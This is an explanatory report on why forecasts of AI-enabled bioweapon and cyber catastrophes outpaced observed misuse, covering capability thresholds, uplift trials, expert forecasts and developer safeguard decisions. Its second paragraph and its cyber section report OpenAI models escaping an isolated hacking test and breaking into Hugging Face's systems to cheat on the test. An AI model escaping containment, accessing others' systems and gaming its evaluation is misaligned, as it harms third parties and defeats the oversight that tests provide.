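# The gap between forecast dangerous AI capabilities and observed misuse

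## The steps between a capable model and a catastrophe

Since 2023, AI developers and biosecurity experts have warned that general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, would soon help people carry out attacks with mass casualties. The models improved, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new ones because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed. By December 2026, some bombers had used chatbots and AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen sharply, but nobody had traced thousands of deaths to an attacker who used an AI model. Whether this discredits the warnings depends on what they predicted and on how much has to happen between a model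 being able to help and an attack succeeding.

Misuse is harm that a person tries to do with an AI system, as distinct from harm that a system does on its own initiative. In July 2026, models from OpenAI escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the episode as a case of both dangerous ability and loss of control. It was not misuse, because no malicious user was behind it.

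A catastrophic incident here means one that causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is close to the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which also counts grave injuries. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set a much lower threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number and uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as one example. An AI-assisted bombing that killed sixty people could therefore be a catastrophe under Californian law but fall well short of one by either company's standard.

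A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance by a developer, at which a model requires stronger safeguards, such as refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans and limits on access. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with basic technical training) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework containing this threshold remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's nearest equivalent covers models that can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons and deploy them.

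Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model can do, or help with, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations range from automated question sets to laboratory studies, and their results are not always conclusive. When Anthropic (2026) revised its policy in February, it acknowledged that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it does not consider those tests a strong argument that the risk is high.

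Many of these tests try to measure uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine. The result depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to find out what Beam's release would add. Twenty people without a science background tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi. The trial was too small to show whether either model helped more. Even a large trial of this design could find no uplift from a model that helps far more than a library does, if the existing model helps just as much.

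Measured uplift also depends on the task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes uplift in bench work from uplift in knowledge, and the two can differ widely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet, but that a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant gain in completed tasks.

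### Seven steps

For an AI model to contribute to a catastrophe, and for the public to learn of its part, seven things have to happen:

1. Someone wants to do great harm.
2. They turn to an AI model.
3. The model is able to help.
4. It does help, despite its safeguards.
5. They get the materials and do the work.
6. The attack succeeds.
7. Investigators discover the AI's part and report it.

Anyone who fails at one step drops out, so the chance of getting from one end to the other is the product of the chances at each step, each conditional on the earlier ones having gone well. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm in this way:

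*expected harm = N × P × h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm per success. *P* is a product, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ, with one factor for each stage of the attack. In the list above, the wish to do harm and the decision to consult a model determine *N*, and the steps from the model's ability to the success of the attack determine *P*. The equation omits discovery because it changes only what the public learns.

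The product is easy to get wrong. At some stages an attacker has several routes and needs only one to work. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. An analyst who enters a single 10% for "gets the materials" therefore understates the danger. Anterola and colleagues account for multiple routes in both acquisition and delivery. The terms can also be correlated. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which splits catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity, rates it a realistic possibility that AI-enabled coordination would raise all three. A model that makes an attack look feasible may also prompt attempts by people who would otherwise never have tried.

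Discovering misuse is the step that discussions most easily leave out. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, distinguish whether a system can serve a malicious purpose, how well it does so, and whether people use it that way in practice. They warn that evidence of actual use is a skewed sample because the people involved try to keep it secret. Developers then select which of the cases they find to publish. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company found on its own service and acted against, and Anthropic states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how often misuse happens.

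### What a threshold covers

A capability threshold concerns only one of the seven steps, whether the model is able to help. OpenAI's table of thresholds lists the ability in one column and the "associated risk" in another. At the High level, that risk is a significantly increased likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terror attacks. Turning the ability into an attack also takes an attacker, a failure of the safeguards, materials and a good deal of work. The capability tests deliberately leave most of this out. OpenAI runs them on versions of a model that almost never refuse, to approximate the most an attacker could extract, and it assesses the safeguards separately.

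*Dark Speculation* (2025) retells an argument for concentrating on ability, made by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. He argues that few people both know how to make a bioweapon and want to use one, and that AI could give would-be attackers the know-how. If that is right, such attacks have been so rare because would-be attackers lacked the know-how, and a model that supplies it removes the main obstacle. The argument is good, but it assumes that a model can pass on the missing skill and that would-be attackers would get through every other step.

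CSIS accounts for those other obstacles by picturing an actor climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible. Some rungs are already there, such as money, expertise or a laboratory, and AI can add more. Whether the actor can reach the gate depends on how many rungs are still missing. A model may help to design an experiment without supplying the materials for it, so the same model can bring a trained expert within reach of the gate and leave a novice far below.

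Critics of the companies' frameworks want the gap between capability and harm quantified. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that the frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but not for risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes criteria that let a risk qualify once someone can identify a plausible path to severe harm, without an explicit estimate of how likely or how large that harm is.

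A developer can judge that a model has a dangerous capability and still consider the risk of catastrophe low. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company judged that the model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, yet considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" with safeguards in place. These judgments are compatible because a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards before anyone gets hurt, and if the safeguards work, no disaster will follow the crossing. But developers also claim that the capabilities themselves increase risk. OpenAI sets its thresholds at capability levels that would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and that claim depends on all the other steps between a capable model and a catastrophe.

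### An example with invented numbers

A model's ability can double while the danger barely increases. As a purely illustrative example that ignores safeguards, suppose 1,000 people a year want to cause an epidemic and ask a model for help. Ten of them have the laboratory skill and equipment to carry out a plan, and nine of those ten could work one out from published literature without AI. The old model gives a workable plan to 40% of the people who need one, and the new model to 80%. Of those who have both a plan and the means to carry it out, one in a hundred succeeds. The expected number of epidemics therefore rises only from 0.094 to 0.098 a year.

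| Illustrative figures, per year | Old model | New model | New model that also teaches laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a workable plan | 405 | 802 | 802 |
| People who can also carry it out | 9.4 | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| Expected successful attacks | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.177 |

With the new model, almost twice as many people have a workable plan, but expected attacks rise by only about 4%, from one every 10.6 years to one every 10.2. This is because laboratory work is the bottleneck, and nearly everyone who can do it could make a workable plan without the model.

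Anterola and colleagues argue that even very large gains at the informational stages may not substantially raise the chance of success while the physical stages stay very hard. This is true in absolute terms, since twice a tiny number is still tiny. But if the chances of success at each stage are independent, doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance, however small the others are. The *relative* change is also small only if skill and knowledge overlap, so that the people who can do the laboratory work are the ones who need the model least.

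The right-hand column shows how fragile the protection is. If the new model also teaches one in a hundred of the unskilled people to do the laboratory work, expected attacks nearly double. Anterola and colleagues call the reassurance from physical barriers time-limited because they see laboratory automation and AI design tools already eroding those barriers.

### Three kinds of forecast

People who warn about dangerous AI may be predicting when a capability will arrive, how likely harm is once it exists, or how many incidents will occur. Listeners often confuse these predictions.

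A forecast of when AI will gain a capability is the easiest kind to check, because a test can settle it without an attack taking place. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 biology and biosecurity experts expected AI to match top virology teams at troubleshooting only after 2030, but later tests showed that it already did. The experts' dates were years too late, but that error isn't evidence of whether anyone would use the models to kill.

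Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI crossed certain thresholds in laboratory coaching and attack planning and nobody took further precautions. The estimate uses six parameters, ranging from the number of people at each level of training to the number of deaths in an epidemic. Under these conditions, the number of people able to engineer a virus grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the chance of an epidemic grows about sevenfold. The 1.0% figure is highly uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.15% to 13%.

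To predict the number of incidents, a forecaster has to get every step right, including how many people want to attack and when. Righetti cites a 2005 survey, long before the current models, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, a forecast that could be tested once the five years had passed.

Murray and colleagues quote a formula from earlier work by Wisakanto and colleagues that keeps the parts separate:

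*P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)*

A forecast of when a capability will arrive concerns only the first factor, and a forecast of harm given that capability concerns the other two. An incident forecast needs all three, plus a count of the people who might try. A year without an attack is therefore direct evidence about an incident forecast but no evidence about when a capability will arrive. Evidence about the probability of harm given the capability builds up only slowly over such years. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but if Righetti's 1.0% were exactly right, 99 years in 100 would still pass without an epidemic of this kind.

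## What was forecast, and for when

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI's biological risks. His company had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts how far language models could help someone misuse biology. Amodei (2023) said in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that some of the necessary steps require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the models he expected in two to three years, he saw a "substantial risk" that, without appropriate guardrails, AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces". Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

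Amodei gave a date for an ability and the risk that comes with it, but he didn't estimate the number of attacks or the probability that anyone would attempt one. He based his forecast on the inputs to AI training. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling every year. He suggested multiplying the three, which gives growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year. This growth is a reason to expect more capable models, but it is not evidence of how many people want to start an epidemic.

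Amodei's two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. His forecast is hard to judge because he put no number on "substantial risk" and because several companies did add guardrails, so the condition he set did not fully hold. His timing was roughly right, since in 2025 developers found that they could no longer rule out meaningful help for novices. "All the missing pieces" looks too strong for the models of mid-2025, which gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory trial with 153 participants.

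### What the experts expected

The most detailed forecast of biological risk appeared in July 2025, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Most of the experts (59%) reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

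Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios where AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalists' answers were much like the experts'.

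These forecasts estimate the chance of harm if AI has a given capability, and even at 1.5%, the median expert expected no such epidemic in 2028. Small differences between the scenarios probably mean little. The median was 1.5% for an AI that matches virologists on a test but 1.25% for an AI that enables half of all non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, though the second sounds more dangerous.

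The experts also estimated when AI would gain these capabilities, and most of their dates fell between 2030 and 2040. The date for matching the virologists was already wrong when the institute published it. The institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

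Some months after the o3 result, Parry, Williams and colleagues put almost the same question to 77 people: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a track record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that their median estimate for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's. If the experts on the earlier panel had meant their conditional estimates literally, the o3 result should have moved that figure towards 1.5%. The two panels had different members, so the comparison is rough. Perhaps few people on the second panel knew of the result, or perhaps it seemed less alarming once it had happened.

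Individual estimates also varied widely around the shared median. A quarter of the 77 put the chance at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least a 200-fold difference. The survey counts laboratory accidents as "human-caused", so terrorism accounts for only part of the 0.3%, and AI-assisted terrorism for a smaller part.

Parry and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether forecasters could predict the result of the 153-person laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI models to complete the three core tasks, but only 5% did. For novices with just the internet, the forecast was 12% and the result 7%. Virologists' forecasts for the AI group were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters' were the closest, at 16%. Experts had thus expected AI to do well on a test later than it did, and then overestimated how much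 it would help beginners in the lab.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Thirty left their estimate for 2028 unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, which brought the median down from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected novices' laboratory performance to improve slowly, with 7% succeeding if the trial were repeated with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. If half of the novices using AI succeeded in a future trial, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk at 1.3%, close to the first panel's figures for its more worrying scenarios.

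### Dates for the next capabilities

Some people who followed the models closely expected much earlier dates than the surveyed experts. In an informal timeline posted online in the second half of 2025, one analyst predicted that AI would become able in late 2025 to help novices acquire and use known biological weapons. It would be able to help experts develop new weapons in late 2026, and novices in early 2028. The analyst thought that models could already help experts with known weapons.

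The later dates have little evidence to support them. The late 2026 date comes from a trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete, which is at best a weak guide to what AI can do in biology. The 2028 date depends on when AI will match human intelligence in general. All four dates are for capabilities, and the analyst left the yearly chance of an attack to later work.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter predictions. In January 2025, its forecast for *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st…* gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would rate a model "High" or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers by the end of the year. Only six people had entered a forecast, too few to represent a consensus. Before the year ended, OpenAI was treating new models as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, so these forecasters too had expected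 the threshold to be reached later than it was.

### The cyber forecasts

Cyberattacks were already common before language models, so forecasters could predict an increase rather than a first case. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mostly by improving existing techniques such as phishing. The agency thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

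The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) looked further ahead. It forecast that attacks would almost certainly become more frequent and intense, but that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely to 2027" and skilled people would have to stay involved. "Almost certainly" and "unlikely" each stand for a fixed probability range on a scale that British intelligence analysts share, which makes the forecast easier to check than Amodei's "substantial risk".

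The agency was right about the increase, since AI-assisted attacks had risen sharply by December 2026. Its forecast that attacks would need skilled people until 2027 was less accurate. Six months after the forecast, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out about 80–90% of an espionage campaign. People still played a small part, so the campaign was consistent with the forecast. By 2026, CSIS's *Who Pays?* was describing models increasingly able to find and attack unknown software flaws with minimal human oversight. The break-in at Hugging Face that July, which no person directed, is hard to reconcile with the forecast.

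*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organization GovAI, covers malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. Such worms depend on rare attack tools that work on widely used software without any action by the victim. GovAI estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop these tools, the additional damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. It puts the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 worm that was plausibly one of the two costliest cyberattacks ever, at about $10 billion. A worm would have to be many times more destructive than NotPetya to count as catastrophic for its damage alone.

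### Questions with a deadline

Forecasting platforms offer a cleaner test because their users assign a probability to a defined event and later learn whether it happened. Several questions about AI-enabled cyberattacks have resolved, all as No.

In May 2023, Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely…* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The forecast ended at 0.5%. That September, users began forecasting Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some…* (2023), which had the same deadline. It drew 132 forecasters and ended at 0.4%. But on a near-identical Metaculus question with a deadline three months earlier, 32 forecasters ended at 35%. They were far too worried, although even they were forecasting a single major attack,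 not a catastrophe.

In December 2025, forecasters began forecasting on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption…* (2025), which covered critical infrastructure in the large economies of the G20 up to July 1, 2026. The threshold for disruption was low: a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could count, as long as credible reports attributed the attack to a state and described a substantial role for AI. The 67 forecasters' final probability was 4%. The question resolved No, which could mean that no such attack took place or that nobody publicly established who was behind one or what AI had contributed.

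The very low percentages may make these forecasters look more accurate than they were. These are the final forecasts, made when almost any dramatic event was improbable because only a few days remained before the questions closed. The forecasts made when the questions opened would be a fairer test.

### Forecasts that count attacks

The nearest thing to a forecast of repeated mass-casualty attacks predates the release of ChatGPT. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 participants, 14 of whom it classed as experts on biological risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that these experts expected 3.4 uses of biological weapons with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the superforecasters expected two. Both figures include attacks by states. Spread evenly, they amount to one attack every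 eight years and one every fourteen. For attacks that kill more than 100,000 people, the experts' median forecast was zero.

Participants were predicting attacks whether or not they involved AI, and they expected more than one would predict from history. Most thought technology in general would make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. Many also doubted that attackers would use them, because such weapons are hard to aim and many simpler ones exist.

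In late 2025, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7% chance that bioengineering would cause a pandemic, or a comparable outbreak among animals or plants, before 2030. That figure includes accidents as well as attacks, and again AI need not have played any part.

Righetti sets thresholds for AI and estimates that crossing them without new precautions would raise expected deaths caused by lone attackers from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The median estimate among eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, was 8,000. These figures average a great many years without an epidemic and a very few in which hundreds of thousands or millions of people die, so they are not predictions of thousands of deaths every year. The forecast has no date, because the higher risk applies only once AI has crossed the thresholds.

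### Where the expectation of a wave came from

None of these numerical forecasts predicted a wave of AI-enabled catastrophes. The median estimates of the chance of a deadly epidemic are around 1% a year, even assuming dangerous capabilities, and the only forecast of several mass-casualty attacks spreads them over almost three decades. People who expected a wave by 2026 must have got the idea from warnings without numbers, and the Senate hearing of July 2023 shows how that could happen.

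The chair, Richard Blumenthal, had read the written testimony. He opened by telling the witnesses that several of them had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Amodei, at least, had written more narrowly of a risk that models would gain an ability.

But Amodei's language became looser during the hearing. In his opening statement, he left out the condition about guardrails and spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He later told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". A listener could reasonably have expected attacks by 2026. Some of the press coverage was more careful than the hearing. Fox News reported that AI could be a few years away from giving bad actors the *capacity*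 for biological attacks, and Reuters noted that Amodei did not think AI could yet help to build a biological weapon.

The table lists the main forecasts in the order in which people made them.

| Forecast | Made | Kind | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, in Williams | 2022 | Incidents | 2 to 3.4 bioweapon attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050 | Open until 2050 |
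| dschwarz and will_aldred | From May 2023 | Incidents | 0.5% chance of a $1 billion infrastructure disaster blamed on an AI cyberattack before 2025 | Did not happen |
| Amodei | July 2023 | Capability | "Substantial risk" within 2–3 years that AI can supply all the missing steps for a biological attack, without guardrails | Developers could not rule out help for novices from 2025; a trial that year found no significant gain in the laboratory |
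| NCSC | May 2025 | Incidents and capability | More frequent and intense cyberattacks; full automation of advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Attacks rose sharply; AI did 80–90% of the work in one campaign |
| Forecasting Research Institute, dates | July 2025 | Capability | Most of the listed capabilities between 2030 and 2040 | AI had reached one by April 2025 and probably a second |
| Forecasting Research Institute, risk | July 2025 | Harm given capability | Chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 rises from 0.3% to 1.5% | Open until the end of 2028 |
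| Righetti | 2025 | Harm given capability | Yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0% | No such epidemic known |
| Informal online timeline | Second half of 2025 | Capability | Help for novices with known weapons in late 2025, for experts with new ones in late 2026, for novices with new ones in early 2028 | Developers could not rule out the first in 2025; the last date is still ahead |
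| Parry and colleagues | After August 2025 | Capability | 27% of novices with AI complete three core laboratory tasks | 5% did |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | From December 2025 | Incidents | 4% chance that a state's AI-enabled attack disrupts G20 infrastructure before July 2026 | Did not happen |

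## When the thresholds were reached, and what that showed

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra protections against biological misuse because the model had come close to one of the company's capability thresholds. The companies said only that their tests could no longer rule out that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but some press coverage reported that it now could.

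Anthropic explained the difference in its system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports its tests of the model. Most of its evaluations are "rule-out" tests. Any model above the threshold should do well on them, so a model that does badly must be below it, but one that does well could be on either side. To find out which, Anthropic needs "rule-in" tests, which are much harder to run because they typically involve trials with people. Every model in the 2025 decisions was in a grey area, because it had done well on the rule-out tests but hadn't clearly passed a rule-in test.

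### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of protections that includes classifiers for biological weapons content and stronger security against theft of the model. The name refers to the protections, and a separate capability threshold determines when a model requires them. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for the protections and had not determined whether the model required them.

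Anthropic had decided on the protections before it had the results. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it resolved to apply the ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to have to debug them. When it announced the decision, Anthropic noted that its policy also required them for any model that it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

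The test results were mixed.

| Test | Lines that Anthropic drew | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the acquisition of a biological weapon, with and without the model | Up to 2.8 times the score without the model: acceptable; 5 times or more: significant additional risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, with five attempts allowed | Below 50%: ruled out; above 80%: ruled in | 83% and 72% |
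| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Average score of human experts, 22.1% | Above it, as was Claude Sonnet 3.7 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet averaged 25% of the available marks, and those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%. Every participant made critical mistakes. The ratio of 2.53 is below the line of 2.8, which is reassuring, but the trial was too small to show whether the true ratio was also below it. Anthropic gave each average a margin of 13 points. If the true averages were 38% and 50%, the ratio would be 1.3, and if they were 12% and 76%, it would be 6.3.

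The trial may have been unable to reach the upper threshold. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times 25% is 125%, and that Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. If nobody can score above 100%, the trial could have cleared the model or left the question open, but it could not have shown "significant additional risk" by that measure.

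Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic released at the same time, raised planning scores by a factor of 1.70 and stayed under the baseline ASL-2 protections.

### ChatGPT agent and Gemini Deep Think

OpenAI made its first "High" rating for biology and chemistry on July 17, 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI defines High in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this and chose the rating as a precaution. Earlier models had been "on the cusp", and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold without any one of them looking important.

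The agent was not clearly more dangerous than o3, a model that OpenAI had placed "below the High capability threshold" (quoted in BGR). On virology troubleshooting questions, the agent scored no higher than earlier models, and even the older GPT-4o beat the human average of 40%. The agent did worse than the median scientist at fixing errors in laboratory protocols. Its clearest gain over o3 was on ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts OpenAI invited to test the agent thought it would mainly help people who already had laboratory experience, and found that its mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

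The July 2025 rating therefore reflected a decision by OpenAI, since no measurement jumped that month and a slightly more cautious company might have given o3 the same rating in April. But the rating changed the argument for releasing the model. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* observed that OpenAI was for the first time calling a model safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities.

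Fortune (2025) reported that the rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That is what High means in OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI had not found that this model could provide such assistance. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, understood the rating correctly and praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI repeated its earlier sentence almost word for word when it released GPT-5.

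Google DeepMind's system makes this misreading harder because it sets an "alert threshold" below the "critical capability level" to warn that a model is approaching it. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reported that the model's knowledge of some stages of some weapons scenarios was sufficient to reach the alert threshold. "Further study" was needed to determine whether it had reached the critical level, at which a model significantly helps people with few resources and so substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties. Google added safeguards in the meantime.

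In cybersecurity, an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already passed the alert threshold. Deep Think solved only 3 of 13 hard challenges in a test of autonomous attacks, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. OpenAI likewise placed ChatGPT agent below High for cybersecurity. In mid-2025 both companies could still rule out that their models had reached these levels in cybersecurity, though they could no longer do so in biology.

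### The Virology Capabilities Test

AI matched expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test years before forecasters expected it to. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the test in April 2025, and this result alarmed people outside the companies more than any other.

The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop it, and many questions came from difficulties in their own experiments. The writers tried to choose problems that a web search would not solve, and they left out explicitly hazardous material. A typical question gives a description, often with an image, and several statements that may be true or false. A person or model must select all the true statements and no false ones to get the mark.

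Expert virologists answered questions from their own specialties that they had not helped to write or review, and they could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. When compared with each virologist on questions from that person's specialty, o3 did better than 94% of them.

The model got more than half of the questions wrong; the 94% is not its share of correct answers. Because the marking is all or nothing, a moderate advantage on each statement can double the final score, so twice the specialists' score does not mean twice their knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that every question had five statements. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the questions entirely right. Someone who judged 85% of the statements correctly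 would get 0.85⁵, or 44%. The model still outscored specialists in their own fields, which is remarkable for a public chatbot.

Making a biological weapon takes much more than this test measures. The questions describe the problem competently, but a novice may not notice that an experiment has failed or know which details matter. The test also supplies candidate answers, so the model only has to recognize the right ones. Nobody has to carry out the advice, and the test doesn't cover obtaining a pathogen, producing it in quantity or releasing it. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test as a measure of knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Google DeepMind similarly says its own multiple-choice tests cover knowledge that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for severe harm.

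Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott drew a much more alarming conclusion in AI Frontiers. They argued that only a few hundred people come from top virology programs, and that if a chatbot gives those people's skills to hundreds of millions, the risk grows "by orders of magnitude". This would follow if the chatbot passed on everything a virologist can do, but the test measures only part of that. Righetti assumed broader abilities and still estimated only a sevenfold increase.

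The companies used the score much more cautiously. They took a low score as enough to rule out dangerous capability, but did not take a high score as enough to establish it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 both beat the human average, but Anthropic kept them under its baseline protections, and OpenAI did not rate o3 High.

### The decisions of 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, again under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk from known chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new kinds of weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19, and called this risk low, though "with substantial uncertainty".

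Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the policy it had revised that month. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the model's system card, the new policy puts less weight on whether a model has passed a rule-in or rule-out test and more on an overall judgment of risk. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. This went further than anything the three companies had written in 2025, when they had said only that they could not rule the possibility out.

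Anthropic's uncertainty about its next models concerned more skilled users. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that its current models could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. "Out of an abundance of caution", it had therefore released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block many biology questions with both beneficial and harmful uses. In November it offered a single underlying model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

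Cybersecurity decisions rest on a different kind of evidence, because a company can watch a model do the dangerous task. A model that finds an unknown flaw in real software has already done part of an attacker's work, and the company can then report the flaw for repair. In biology, no responsible company would let volunteers finish making a pathogen to see whether its model had helped. By July 2026, new models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). This shows that models can find flaws, but not how much that ability helps attackers. Google DeepMind approaches that question by estimating how far a model could cut the cost of each step in a high-impact attack.

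### "Well below the threshold"

In its September 2026 statement, Anthropic also said that tests "clearly showed" its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. A reader who remembered the May 2025 announcement could take this for a retraction.

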